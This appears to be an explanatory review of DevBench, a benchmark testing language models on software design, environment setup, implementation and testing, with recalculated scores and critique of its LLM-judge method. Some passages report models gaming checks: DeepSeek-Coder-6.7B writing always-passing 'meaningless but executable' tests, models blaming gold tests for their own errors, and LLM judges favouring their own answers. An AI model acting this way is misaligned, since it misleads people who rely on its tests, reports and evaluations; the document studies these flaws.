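# DevBench: testing language models on each stage of software development

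## What DevBench is and how it was built

DevBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, for large language models that write software. It covers five stages of development: designing the program, setting up the environment it runs in, writing the code, testing the whole program against its requirements, and testing its parts. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory published it in March 2024 with colleagues at six universities, Alibaba and ByteDance. It uses 22 small repositories from GitHub, the main public host of program code. A repository is the folder that holds all of a project's files, including source code, tests, build scripts and documentation.

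The best-known coding benchmarks of the time tested narrower parts of this work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. In each one, the model sees the first line of a Python function and a comment describing what the function should do, and writes the rest. An average of 7.7 small tests per problem check whether the result works. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses real projects, asking models to repair existing code to fix 2,294 problems that users had reported on GitHub for 12 popular Python repositories. The repositories average 438,000 lines, but the human repairs change only about 33 lines each.

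A model could do well on both without deciding how to divide a program into files or which outside packages it needs. In *DevBench*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that no existing dataset treated software development as a series of connected phases, and that none scored design or environment setup. Two of the researchers behind SWE-bench, John Yang and Shunyu Yao, also co-wrote DevBench.

Some systems already took language models through a whole project. In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model design, write and test a program from a short request, such as one for a board game. They considered it often impractical to write test cases for so many kinds of software, so they checked whether the code contained unfinished placeholders, whether it compiled and ran, and how closely a numerical representation of the code resembled that of the request. A program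 can pass all of those checks and still compute the wrong answer. DevBench starts from finished programs that come with tests, so an evaluator can check a model's version by running those tests on it.

### The five tasks

DevBench's tasks follow the order of the waterfall model, an early way of organising software projects in which a team finishes each phase before starting the next and passes its results forward. Li and colleagues cite Winston Royce, the American computer scientist whose 1970 paper is usually credited with the idea. DevBench covers the middle phases. It supplies the requirements and has no tasks on deployment or on maintenance after release, the part of the work that SWE-bench samples.

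Suppose a DevBench project is a small unit converter in Python that should print 3.107 when a user types `convert 5 km mi`. The product requirements document (PRD) describes what the software must do. For the converter, it would list the accepted units, the number of decimals to print and the error message for someone who tries to turn kilometres into kilograms. The model receives the PRD at every stage.

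In the software design task, the model receives only the PRD. It produces two UML diagrams, which are standard drawings of a program, and writes them in Mermaid, a plain-text notation for diagrams. The class diagram shows the program's parts and how they relate. Here it might show a `UnitTable` that stores the conversion factors and a `Converter` that looks them up. The sequence diagram shows the order in which the parts call each other after the user types a command. The model also writes an architecture design, which in DevBench means the tree of files and folders planned for the finished project. Nothing runs at this stage, so there is no environment. An LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers, compares the design with one from another model.

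In the next stage, environment setup, the model has the PRD, the UML diagrams and the architecture design, and it writes a dependency file listing the outside packages that the program needs. The evaluator starts with a basic environment inside Docker, a tool for running software in isolation, and installs the listed packages with Conda for Python, Gradle for Java or NPM for JavaScript. It then runs the repository's example commands. If the converter relies on a package for reading numbers in different formats and the model left it out, the examples crash. The score is the share of examples that run.

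This task covers only 12 of the 22 repositories. Li and colleagues left out the easier Python projects, as well as all C and C++ projects because they saw no universally accepted and convenient dependency manager for those languages.

For implementation, the model gets the same documents and writes the source code, file by file. The evaluator runs the code in a reference environment with the right packages already installed, so a mistake in the model's dependency file does not affect the score here. The score is the pass rate on two kinds of test. Acceptance tests check whether the whole program does what the requirements ask, for example by running `convert 5 km mi` and comparing the printed answer with 3.107. Unit tests check small parts of the program, such as the function that returns the number of metres in a mile.

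In the remaining two tasks, the model writes the tests itself. For acceptance testing, it reads the PRD, the design documents and optionally the source code, then writes commands and the output it expects from each. The evaluator runs the commands in the reference environment against the reference implementation, which is the repository's original code, cleaned and known to work. A prediction is correct if it matches the reference output. For example, if the reference converter prints 3.107, a prediction of 3.2 is wrong. Li and colleagues call this score the oracle test. Some repositories are libraries, collections of functions for other programs to use. They have no command line, so their tests call the functions directly.

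Unit testing follows the same procedure for single functions and classes, and the inputs include the source code. It is also scored on statement coverage, the share of the program's executable statements that run at least once during testing. If no test attempts an impossible conversion, for example, the converter's error-handling lines never run and coverage is lower. The two JavaScript repositories have no unit-testing task because Li and colleagues regarded them as static web pages whose functions offer little to unit test.

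### Reference inputs

At each stage, DevBench gives the model reference inputs, the human-prepared output of the earlier stages, in place of the model's own output. Its earlier mistakes therefore don't carry over, as they would in a real waterfall project, where a team has to build on its own decisions. For example, if the model's class diagram for the converter left out the error message for incompatible units, the diagram it receives during implementation still includes that message.

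This makes each score easier to interpret. When a model fails at implementation, a bad design of its own cannot be the cause, and models that write code for the same repository work from the same plan. However, the scores do not measure how errors carry over from stage to stage. A small flaw in a file tree might ruin everything after it, or the model might notice the flaw while coding and work around it. The five scores also do not combine into an estimate of how often a model could take a project from requirements to tested program.

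Li and colleagues write that their framework can run end to end, with each stage using the model's own earlier output, or in a "Copilot mode" in which a person corrects the output between stages. In a closing impact statement, they say it is increasingly important to understand how one task's output affects later tasks. However, all their reported results use reference inputs.

The reference unit tests would also be a problem in an end-to-end run, because they call functions by the names in the reference design. A model that designed its own converter and named a method `to_unit` where the reference has `convert` would fail those tests even if its program worked correctly. Acceptance tests that use only commands from the PRD would still apply, but they are a minority of the tests in the dataset.

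### How the team assembled the repositories

Few public repositories contain everything the five tasks require. Design documents are especially rare, and many small projects have few tests. Li and colleagues thought writing whole repositories from scratch was impractical, so they took existing ones and added what was missing.

DevBench draws its projects from a large copy of GitHub's contents, filtered for well-structured repositories with a cap on total lines so that the models of the day would have some chance of success. The repositories in the final set range from 62 to 779 lines. Postgraduate students set up each project by following its README file, ran the code to confirm that it worked, and removed unneeded files. They also ran the existing unit and acceptance tests or wrote new ones, until the tests agreed with the program's behaviour and covered enough of its code.

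The students prepared the design documents last. Working from guidelines and templates, they drew up class diagrams, sequence diagrams and file trees, and checked that these matched the code. The account of this phase does not mention the PRDs, the only type of document that every task depends on, so it is unclear from it who wrote them.

In a waterfall project, the design comes before the code and is partly a guess. Here the students derived the design from code that already ran, so the diagrams describe a solution that exists and whose parts fit together. The model therefore has a more reliable plan for the implementation task than most programmers get, although it starts without any code and Li and colleagues describe the task as generating "an entire code repository from scratch".

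The per-repository table at the end of the paper gives the size of each project. Adding up its rows produces these totals:

| Language | Repositories | Code files | Lines of code | Mean lines per repository | Acceptance tests | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 10 | 22 | 2,763 | 276 | 30 | 124 |
| C/C++ | 5 | 35 | 2,475 | 495 | 27 | 59 |
| Java | 5 | 27 | 2,619 | 524 | 12 | 41 |
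| JavaScript | 2 | 12 | 455 | 228 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 22 | 96 | 8,312 | 378 | 73 | 224 |

The benchmark contains about 8,300 lines of code, less than a fiftieth of the average SWE-bench project. Its projects cover language processing, image processing, databases, web pages and command-line tools, with only a handful of examples of each. The tests are also unevenly distributed: one Python repository of 198 lines has 38 of the 224 unit tests, while six of the 22 repositories have only one acceptance test each, so their acceptance score at the implementation stage is either 0 or 100%.

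The reference tests are also less thorough in Java than in the other languages. Based on the per-repository figures, average statement coverage is about 92 percent in Python and 95 percent in C/C++, but only about 63 percent in Java. (The paper's summary table lists 64.9 percent for Java, which does not match the average of its rows.) Li and colleagues say the Java figure is low because they wrote no tests for interfaces to outside libraries that the required functions do not use.

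The summary table contains a larger error about JavaScript. It gives the two JavaScript repositories an average of 617 lines, the highest of any language, and Li and colleagues conclude that these repositories have the most files and lines and so pose a substantial challenge. The per-repository table lists them at 232 and 223 lines. It also gives their lengths in tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, as 492 and 741, which average 616.5, so someone evidently averaged the wrong column. On the correct figures, the JavaScript repositories have the fewest lines on average of the four groups. They don't have the most files either, since C/C++ projects average seven files and JavaScript projects six. The JavaScript projects may still be hard, because they use Vue.js, a web framework with its own conventions, but their size is not evidence of that. The revised version of December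 2024, *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), still contains the mistake.

### The baseline system and the models

Li and colleagues extended ChatDev to build the program that presents DevBench's tasks to a model and collects its answers. Chen Qian, ChatDev's first author, also co-wrote the DevBench paper. ChatDev divides a project into phases and each phase into small subtasks. In every subtask, two copies of a language model talk until they agree on a solution, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Only the agreed solution moves on to the next phase, which limits how much text a model must read.

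The extension adds the tasks ChatDev lacked, including UML diagrams, environment setup and acceptance testing. It also adds support for several programming languages and replaces ChatDev's brief requests, typically under 100 words, with full PRDs. Li and colleagues reasoned that a short request leaves too much open for anyone to tell whether a model has followed it.

During implementation the model writes one file per turn, because its output length is limited. The order is fixed in advance so that each file comes after the files it depends on. For the converter, the model would write the table of units first, then the conversion code, and finally the file that reads the user's command. Li and colleagues left the question of whether models could plan this order themselves to future work. One drawback of writing in sequence is that, without a review, the model can't go back to fix a mistake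 in the first file that shows up while it is writing the third.

The system runs in three modes. In No-Review, the model acts as programmer and its answer is final. In Normal-Review, a second copy of the model acts as reviewer and corrects the answer where it sees a need, using only the answer's text. In Execution-Feedback, the reviewer also sees the program's run results and error messages before the code is revised. Comparing the last two modes can show whether a model finds its mistakes by reading or needs to see the program fail.

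Li and colleagues first tried the modes on part of the benchmark with three of the models. They then chose one mode per task for the full comparison:

- Execution-Feedback for environment setup and implementation
- Normal-Review, with the source code visible, for acceptance testing
- No-Review, with the source code visible, for unit testing

DevBench acknowledges that its choice for acceptance testing departs from ordinary practice, since people who write acceptance tests do not usually see the source code. Picking the modes on repositories that also count towards the final scores may raise those scores slightly.

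Li and colleagues tested eight models. Two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the January 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo. The other six were open models that specialise in code. Three were versions of Meta's CodeLlama-Instruct, with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, and three were versions of DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero for the four tasks other than design. The DevBench page on GitHub also includes results for an older version of GPT-4-Turbo.

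The paper reports using one round of review in both review modes to save cost, but the released code defaults to two. A new model tested with the default settings therefore gets an extra chance to correct its work, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the published ones.

### Versions and names

The original paper, from March 2024, used the name DevBench. The third version on the preprint server arXiv, from December 2024, uses the name DevEval and has a new title with the subtitle "A Case Study". It reports the same repositories, models and scores, and adds a section on limitations, one of which is that 22 repositories may not capture the variety of real software development. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) published the work under the new title and name in January 2025 at COLING, an international computational linguistics conference.

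Another benchmark already had the new name, DevEval. A group at Peking University and other institutions, with Jia Li as first author, had released it in January 2024, two months before DevBench appeared. In that benchmark, a model writes a single function inside an existing Python project. The first version (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, *DevEval*) had 2,690 functions from 119 projects, and the version published that August (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) had 1,825 from 115. Both benchmarks have a first author with the surname Li, so they are easy to confuse in citations. A reported score of 53 percent for GPT-4 on DevEval comes from Jia Li's benchmark.

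Another benchmark now uses the old name too. Microsoft's *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), released in January 2026 and later revised, contains 1,800 code-completion exercises in six programming languages. Its categories come from records of how developers use completion tools. The revised version tests models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but their scores do not measure performance on the 22 repositories from Shanghai.

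## What running the code showed

In four of DevBench's five tasks, the evaluator runs something the model wrote and counts how much of it works. GPT-4-Turbo had the best overall results in March 2024, but scored below 10% on implementation and below 50% on everything else. The table gives Li and colleagues' published results for six of the eight models, in percent. All eight date from 2023 or early 2024, so their scores are not a guide to current systems.

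| Model | Implementation, acceptance tests | Implementation, unit tests | Environment setup | Unit testing | Statement coverage (where tests ran) | Acceptance testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.1 | 8.0 | 41.7 | 36.5 | 33.2 (66.3) | 29.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.2 | 4.3 | 33.3 | 28.7 | 24.6 (61.4) | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4.4 | 5.5 | 16.7 | 32.8 | 35.7 (79.4) | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 2.9 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 28.2 (70.6) | 20.5 |
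| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 2.7 (27.0) | 0.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 (71.0) | 0.0 |

The smallest models clearly perform far worse than the largest on most tasks. Finer comparisons depend on how Li and colleagues computed each column, and their method varied between columns.

### Implementation

For implementation, Li and colleagues weight each repository by its lines of code, on the grounds that length measures difficulty:

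`score = sum(lines × pass rate) / sum(lines)`

The pass rate is the share of a repository's reference tests that the model's code passes, and the overall score weights each repository by its lines of code. A model that passed every acceptance test in the four smallest repositories (62, 144, 162 and 168 lines) and failed everything else would finish 4 of the 22 projects (18%). Its score would be 6.4% (536 / 8,312), calculated from the paper's per-repository table. A model that finished only one project of 540 lines would score 6.5%. The largest repository has 779 lines and accounts for 9.4% of the possible score, more than any model scored on the whole task.

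The paper breaks the implementation results down by language but not by repository, so the number of projects that any model finished is unknown. The line counts do set a limit, however. GPT-4-Turbo's 7.1% on acceptance tests corresponds to about 590 lines, and the five smallest repositories together have 734. It can therefore have passed every acceptance test in four projects at most, and in none of the four largest, which each have more than 600 lines. It may also have finished no project at all and collected its score from partial passes. For the weaker models the scores amount to very little. CodeLlama-13B and CodeLlama-34B each got 0.6% on acceptance tests, which is what a model would get for passing one of the four acceptance tests in a 198-line repository. (These are also calculations from the paper's tables.)

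Li and colleagues describe the other tasks as relatively simple compared with implementation. Part of the difference in scores could come from the weighting, since they weight repositories equally for the other tasks but not for implementation. Based on the line counts, equal weighting would raise GPT-4-Turbo's acceptance-test score for implementation from 7.1% to about 19% if all its passes came from the smallest projects. That is still below the 29.2% it scored for writing its own acceptance tests, but the gap could be much smaller than it looks.

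The weighting also gives more influence to the languages in which models did worst. Li and colleagues found that models struggled particularly with Java and C/C++, which they attribute to the languages' strict syntax. By calculation, Java and C/C++ account for 10 of the 22 repositories but 61% of the lines. These projects are also longer and have more files than the Python ones, so the breakdown by language cannot separate the effects of syntax and size.

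### Environment setup

The environment-setup scores look more encouraging, but they come from only 12 repositories. GPT-4-Turbo's 41.7% works out to 5 of 12, GPT-3.5-Turbo's 33.3% to 4, and the lowest score, 8.3%, to 1. Li and colleagues warn that randomness affects this task more than the others and promise to fix the problem in future work, but the revised paper of December 2024 still uses the same 12 repositories.

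A confidence interval indicates roughly how far such a score might move with a different dozen projects of the same kind. The usual method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated benchmarks to show that this method produces intervals that are too narrow when there are few questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For 1 success in 12, the method gives a range from about −7% to 24%, even though a pass rate can't be negative.

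Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval. For a pass rate p on n items, the Wilson interval is

`(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)`

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Applying it to the paper's scores gives about 19% to 68% for GPT-4-Turbo and about 1.5% to 35% for CodeLlama-7B.

The overlap between these intervals does not settle the comparison, because both models worked on the same 12 repositories and comparing them repository by repository is more sensitive. The paper does not list which repositories each model set up. In the case most favourable to GPT-4-Turbo, its five successes include CodeLlama-7B's only one, so the models differ on four repositories, all in GPT-4-Turbo's favour. If the models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight, far more often than the usual standard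 of one in twenty. So this column does not reliably separate even the highest-scoring model from the lowest.

Li and colleagues write that open models "largely fall behind" GPT-4-Turbo at building environments. That may well be true, but 12 repositories are too few to establish it. CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B each built environments for three, one fewer than GPT-3.5-Turbo and one more than the larger model in its own family.

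### Unit tests written by models

For the unit tests that models write, the paper reports an oracle score and two averages of statement coverage. Overall coverage includes every repository and counts a repository as zero if the model's tests did not run there. Conditional coverage, shown in brackets in the table, leaves out repositories where the tests did not run. The introduction highlights DeepSeek-Coder-33B's conditional coverage of 79.4%, and Li and colleagues take the high conditional scores as a sign of promising ability.

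Dividing overall coverage by conditional coverage gives the share of repositories in which a model's tests ran. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B, 35.7 / 79.4 is 0.45, or 9 of the 20 repositories that have a unit-testing task. For CodeLlama-7B, 3.6 / 71.0 is 0.05, so its conditional coverage of 71.0% comes from a single repository. GPT-4-Turbo's tests ran in 10. The paper does not report these counts, but the same division gives a whole number of repositories, within rounding, for all eight models.

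The counts also suggest that the larger models were fairly good at predicting what a function would return, but often failed to produce a test file that worked at all. Li and colleagues treat tests as executable when their oracle score is above zero, so repositories without executable tests add nothing to the oracle average. GPT-4-Turbo's 36.5% over 20 repositories therefore comes from only 10 of them, on which it averaged 73%. DeepSeek-Coder-33B also averaged about 73% on its nine. These calculated averages are somewhat too high, because they exclude any repository where the tests ran but every prediction was wrong.

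High coverage does not mean that tests would catch mistakes. For example, a test for a program that converts kilometres to miles could call the conversion function and check only that the answer is a number. It would run the important lines but still pass if the conversion factor were wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls coverage a weak proxy for finding faults, citing research in which coverage and fault detection were not strongly correlated once the number of tests was held constant. It prefers mutation analysis, in which an evaluator introduces small faults, called mutants, and checks whether the tests fail.

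More recent evidence supports using coverage in some circumstances. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. They gave the models both the buggy and the repaired version of each method. Some coverage measures were useful for comparing models when the models worked from correct code and the aim was to catch bugs introduced later, but coverage was unreliable when the code they were given might already contain the bug.

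DevBench gives the model working source code, which is the favourable case for writing tests. Its overall coverage scores are some evidence of how well a model's tests would protect a finished program against later changes, but much weaker evidence of whether the model could find an existing bug.

### Acceptance tests written by models

The oracle test also doesn't distinguish good tests from tests that check nothing, because the reference program is correct and both pass on it. For the distance converter, a model could write a test that runs `convert 5 km mi` and reports success whatever the program prints.

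Li and colleagues found that in acceptance testing, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B set arbitrary criteria and always gave a positive result. Its score of 20.5% is the highest of any open model on the task, but the tests behind it were "meaningless but executable", according to a note in the results table. Without it, the best open model is DeepSeek-Coder-33B with 13.6%, less than half of GPT-4-Turbo's score. It is hard to know how far the problem extends, because Li and colleagues describe it as a tendency of smaller models, citing this one as an example, and did not check the quality of the tests by hand.

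The revised paper proposes structured test templates as a remedy. A template would contain explicit instructions and unfinished assertions, the statements in a test that compare a result with the expected one. A template for the converter might run the command and leave a blank for the expected output. The model could no longer skip the comparison, but it might still fill the blank with something that is always true. Li and colleagues do not report testing the idea.

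Mutation analysis would address the problem more directly. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, a 2025 benchmark of model-written unit tests, counts a mutant (an altered copy of the code) as "killed" if a set of tests passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. DevBench's oracle test checks only that the tests pass on the original code. A test that always reports success can pass that check, but it would kill no mutants and so score zero under mutation analysis.

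### Review and execution feedback

DevBench compared the three prompting modes on a subset of the repositories. Execution feedback raised GPT-4-Turbo's implementation scores from 3.0% to 8.9% on acceptance tests and from 0.0% to 4.2% on unit tests. The other two models' scores did not change between modes. CodeLlama-34B scored 0.0% on acceptance tests and 1.4% on unit tests, and DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 1.5% and 4.2%.

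Review without run results did not change the implementation scores for any of the three. According to Li and colleagues, the reviewers tended to encourage the programmer and suggest unnecessary error handling or reorganisation.

The first version of the paper says that only execution feedback yields "notable and consistent improvements", and the revised version keeps that phrase in a slightly softer sentence. The results do not support "consistent", since only one of the three models, GPT-4-Turbo, improved. Its gain is also less certain than the score suggests, because the repositories are few and weighted by length, so one or two projects could account for all of it.

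Li and colleagues complain that models often blamed the test programs for their own errors, even though the prompt made clear that these were the "gold" tests. This suggests that at least some of the feedback models received came from the same tests that determined their scores. If so, the implementation results partly measure how well a model can debug against known tests, which is easier than writing code that passes tests it has never seen.

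Review had more effect when models wrote acceptance tests. GPT-4-Turbo's oracle score rose from 3.6% to 7.7% with plain review, and to 14.9% when it could also read the source code. DeepSeek-Coder-33B's scores were 0.0%, 4.2% and 15.6%, while CodeLlama-34B scored zero in all three conditions. Li and colleagues did not test access to the source code without review, so its separate effect is unknown.

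Unsurprisingly, the source code helps, since a model that can read it can work out what the program will print. But the model may then describe what the code does instead of what the requirements ask for. These are the same when the reference program is correct, but they differ when it is faulty. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote bug-revealing tests less often when they started from buggy code.

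For unit tests, where the model always had the source code, review did more harm than good. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 35.1% to 22.6% and DeepSeek-Coder-33B from 27.2% to 22.5%, while CodeLlama-34B rose from 10.7% to 12.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the longer input, and also to imprecise suggestions from the reviewer. The coverage figures are again consistent with a subset of eight repositories. By that rough count, the number with working tests fell from five to three for GPT-4-Turbo, rose from two to three for CodeLlama-34B and stayed at four for DeepSeek-Coder-33B.

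So one or two repositories can determine which mode looks best. Scores on the subset also don't reliably predict scores on the whole benchmark. In the mode that Li and colleagues chose for acceptance testing, GPT-4-Turbo scored 14.9% on the subset and 29.2% on all repositories.

### How strict the tests are

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the flat implementation scores. They say that execution feedback notably improved the quality of the code, and that their tests are "too rigorous and sparse" to show it. This is plausible. If a program has ten faults and the model repairs nine, the last one may still stop the program from compiling, and then every test fails as before. With only one acceptance test in six of the repositories, there is often no partial progress to record. (A footnote in the same paper takes a different view, describing the test cases for tasks other than environment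 setup as "rich".)

The argument shows only that the unchanged scores of the two open models are weak evidence against execution feedback. It is not evidence for execution feedback, because Li and colleagues report no measurement of the quality improvement they observed.

The unit tests also require the code to use the internal names in the reference design. The model receives that design before it writes the code, so a wrong name is a failure to follow instructions, and on a team it would break other people's code. The unit-test score therefore measures whether the code follows the given design as well as whether it works.

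The published scores give no sign that naming was the main obstacle. Five of the eight models did slightly better on the unit tests than on the acceptance tests, which depend much less on internal names. The comparison is loose, because a program that fails as a whole can still contain functions that work.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* that DevBench and similar benchmarks supply designs or tests in advance so that the model's code will fit the existing tests, whereas a realistic task would supply only the requirements. In their own benchmark, the model chooses its own design, and a separate AI agent then rewrites the original project's tests to fit the new code, which the agent cannot change. The model is no longer penalized for an unexpected method name, but a test can now pass or fail because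 the agent made a mistake when rewriting it.

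## What judged designs and the reading of failures showed

Li and colleagues used an LLM judge to evaluate software designs, which can't be run. They also read the code that models wrote and described what went wrong. Both methods can pick up things that test scores miss, but they depend much more on the judgement of the person or model doing the reading.

### How the judging worked

To limit costs, Li and colleagues used only 8 of the 22 repositories. GPT-3.5-Turbo served as the baseline, so each comparison set one of its designs against another model's design for the same subtask. Eight repositories, eight contestants and three subtasks (class diagram, sequence diagram and file tree) make 192 pairs. (The results table lists only seven contestants. The eighth was probably an older version of GPT-4-Turbo.)

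GPT-4-Turbo judged the designs in pairs. For each pair, it received the task, guidance on what makes a good design, and the two designs, labelled only as Response 1 and Response 2. It had to name the better design before giving its reasons, so the written reasons cannot have influenced the choice.

LLM judges sometimes favour an answer because it comes first or last. To reduce this position bias, Li and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, for a total of 384 judgements. They counted a pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

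The judge applied two criteria. "General principles" covers whether each part of the design has one clear job, whether the parts depend on each other as little as possible, and whether programmers could read, build and test the result. It also includes points specific to each type of design, such as suitable complexity for class diagrams and standard folder conventions for file trees. "Faithfulness" covers whether the design does everything the PRD requires and nothing else. For the unit converter, a design with all the code in one huge class would do badly on general principles, and even a tidy design would do badly on faithfulness if it also converted currencies, which is not in the PRD.

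Under its prompt, the judge also had to mark down wordy answers and give extra credit for clear formatting. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from presentation.

### Win rates

Li and colleagues published two sets of win rates, one that includes ties and one that leaves them out. The first set is consistent with 24 pairs per model, with each tie counted as half a win. The paper prints only percentages, so the counts below are calculated by combining the two sets, which gives the number of wins, ties and losses behind almost every figure.

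| Model (against GPT-3.5-Turbo) | General principles, win rate with ties | Won / tied / lost | Faithfulness, win rate with ties | Won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 97.9% | 23 / 1 / 0 | 97.9% | 23 / 1 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 52.1% | 7 / 11 / 6 | 50.0% | equal wins and losses |
| CodeLlama-34B | 39.6% | 5 / 9 / 10 | 33.3% | 3 / 10 / 11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 35.4% | 6 / 5 / 13 | 35.4% | 5 / 7 / 12 |
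| CodeLlama-13B | 18.8% | 2 / 5 / 17 | 14.6% | 1 / 5 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 16.7% | 1 / 6 / 17 | 16.7% | 1 / 6 / 17 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 4.2% | 1 / 0 / 23 | 8.3% | 1 / 2 / 21 |

GPT-4-Turbo lost no comparisons, and CodeLlama-7B won only one on each criterion. DeepSeek-Coder-33B's 52.1% against GPT-3.5-Turbo comes from seven wins, six losses and eleven ties, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

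Li and colleagues report that larger models wrote better designs, and within both open families the win rates rise with size on both criteria. Their claim that the open models were relatively weak on faithfulness has little support. Three of the six open models scored lower on faithfulness than on general principles, two scored the same and one scored higher. The largest drop, CodeLlama-34B's, amounts to one and a half pairs out of 24.

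### Agreement with people

To check the judge, Li and colleagues had people compare the same pairs of designs. They collected three human annotations per pair, shuffling the order of the two designs, and used the majority verdict as the standard. Leaving out ties, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the human majority 79.2% of the time on general principles and 83.2% on faithfulness. With ties included, agreement fell to 60.4% and 51.6%, consistent with 116 and 99 of the 192 pairs.

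Li and colleagues reply that a tie is hard to define for such complicated documents, and they conclude that GPT-4-Turbo "could serve as a good alternative" for automated evaluation. Their point about ties is fair, but leaving ties out also removes many of the close cases, where a judge's reliability matters most.

Even the 79.2% agreement with people is weak evidence that GPT-4-Turbo can tell which of two similar designs is better, because so many of the contests were one-sided. By the counts in the table, a judge that ignored the designs and always picked whichever model in the pair won more often overall would match 110 of GPT-4-Turbo's 131 decisive verdicts on general principles, or 84%. GPT-4-Turbo's agreement with people could therefore come largely from recognising which model is stronger in general.

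The paper does not report how often the human annotators agreed with each other. This figure would help, since a judge can hardly be expected to match people more closely than they match one another. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a review of research on models that work with such diagrams, found that studies report agreement between human raters inconsistently.

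DevBench co-author Lin Shi and colleagues later examined position bias in more detail in *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2024). They gave DevBench's designs to 15 LLM judges, this time using a human design as the baseline. When the researchers swapped the order of the two designs, GPT-4-Turbo kept its choice in 79% of cases, while Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, did so in only 23%. Random variation explains few of GPT-4-Turbo's changes, because the model gave the same answer 97% of the time when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. Judges changed their choices more often when the two designs were close in quality.

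DevBench's own results show the same pattern. On general principles, 37 of the 168 pairs in the table are ties (22%), which is about what a 79% consistency rate would produce. Eleven of them involve DeepSeek-Coder-33B, the model closest to the baseline. Counting inconsistent verdicts as ties was sensible because it stops presentation order from deciding the winner, but it can't recover the information that a more consistent judge would have provided.

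The problem persists with newer judges, at least for code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that the best LLM judges matched developers' preferences only 6–18% above random guessing. Because that study covers code and not diagrams, it does not show that DevBench's agreement figures are wrong, but it is a reason to check a judge against people again for each new kind of task.

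### GPT-4-Turbo as judge and contestant

GPT-4-Turbo judged its own designs and gave them the highest win rate in the table. DevBench followed the method of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which had raised the possibility that models favour their own answers but had too little data to settle it.

There is now better evidence that models favour their own work when judging. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that writing better answers would not count as favouritism. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others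 did, by an average of 1.22 places.

A model can be right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, factual and coding questions with answers that could be checked. When strong models chose their own answer over another model's, they were mostly right. But when their own answer was wrong and the other was right, they often still chose their own. On the coding problems, large models did this in roughly 50–75% of such cases.

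Some of this apparent self-preference may be confusion more than favouritism, since a model that got a question wrong is also likely to be bad at judging answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judges picked the substitute almost as often as their own answer. On average, confusion accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, although a real bias remained for some models and tasks.

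This suggests that GPT-4-Turbo's 97.9% on DevBench may be somewhat inflated, but that its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo is probably real. If the two models' designs were equally good, self-preference would have had to reverse about half of the 24 comparisons to produce this result, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was clearly the weaker model. It is harder to say whether the judge was fair to the open models. They were always compared with a model from OpenAI, which also made the judge, so they would have been at a disadvantage if GPT-4-Turbo favours designs that resemble its own.

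Li and colleagues had the data to check both points, because people had compared the same pairs. Human win rates for each model would show whether GPT-4-Turbo favored its own designs, but the paper reports only the overall agreement.

### What went wrong in the code

Li and colleagues attribute about 90% of the compilation and execution errors in C, C++ and Java to mistakes in build files, which specify the source files to compile, the packages to include and the tasks to run. C and C++ projects in DevBench use Makefiles, and Java projects use Gradle files. Models often left out source files, packages or tasks, and even GPT-4-Turbo made basic syntax errors. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too few build files in training.

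This complicates the paper's explanation that implementation scores in Java and C/C++ are low because of the languages' strict syntax. A program that doesn't build fails every test, however good its code is. If faulty build files caused most of the failures, the scores are weaker evidence of whether models can write Java or C++ than they appear to be.

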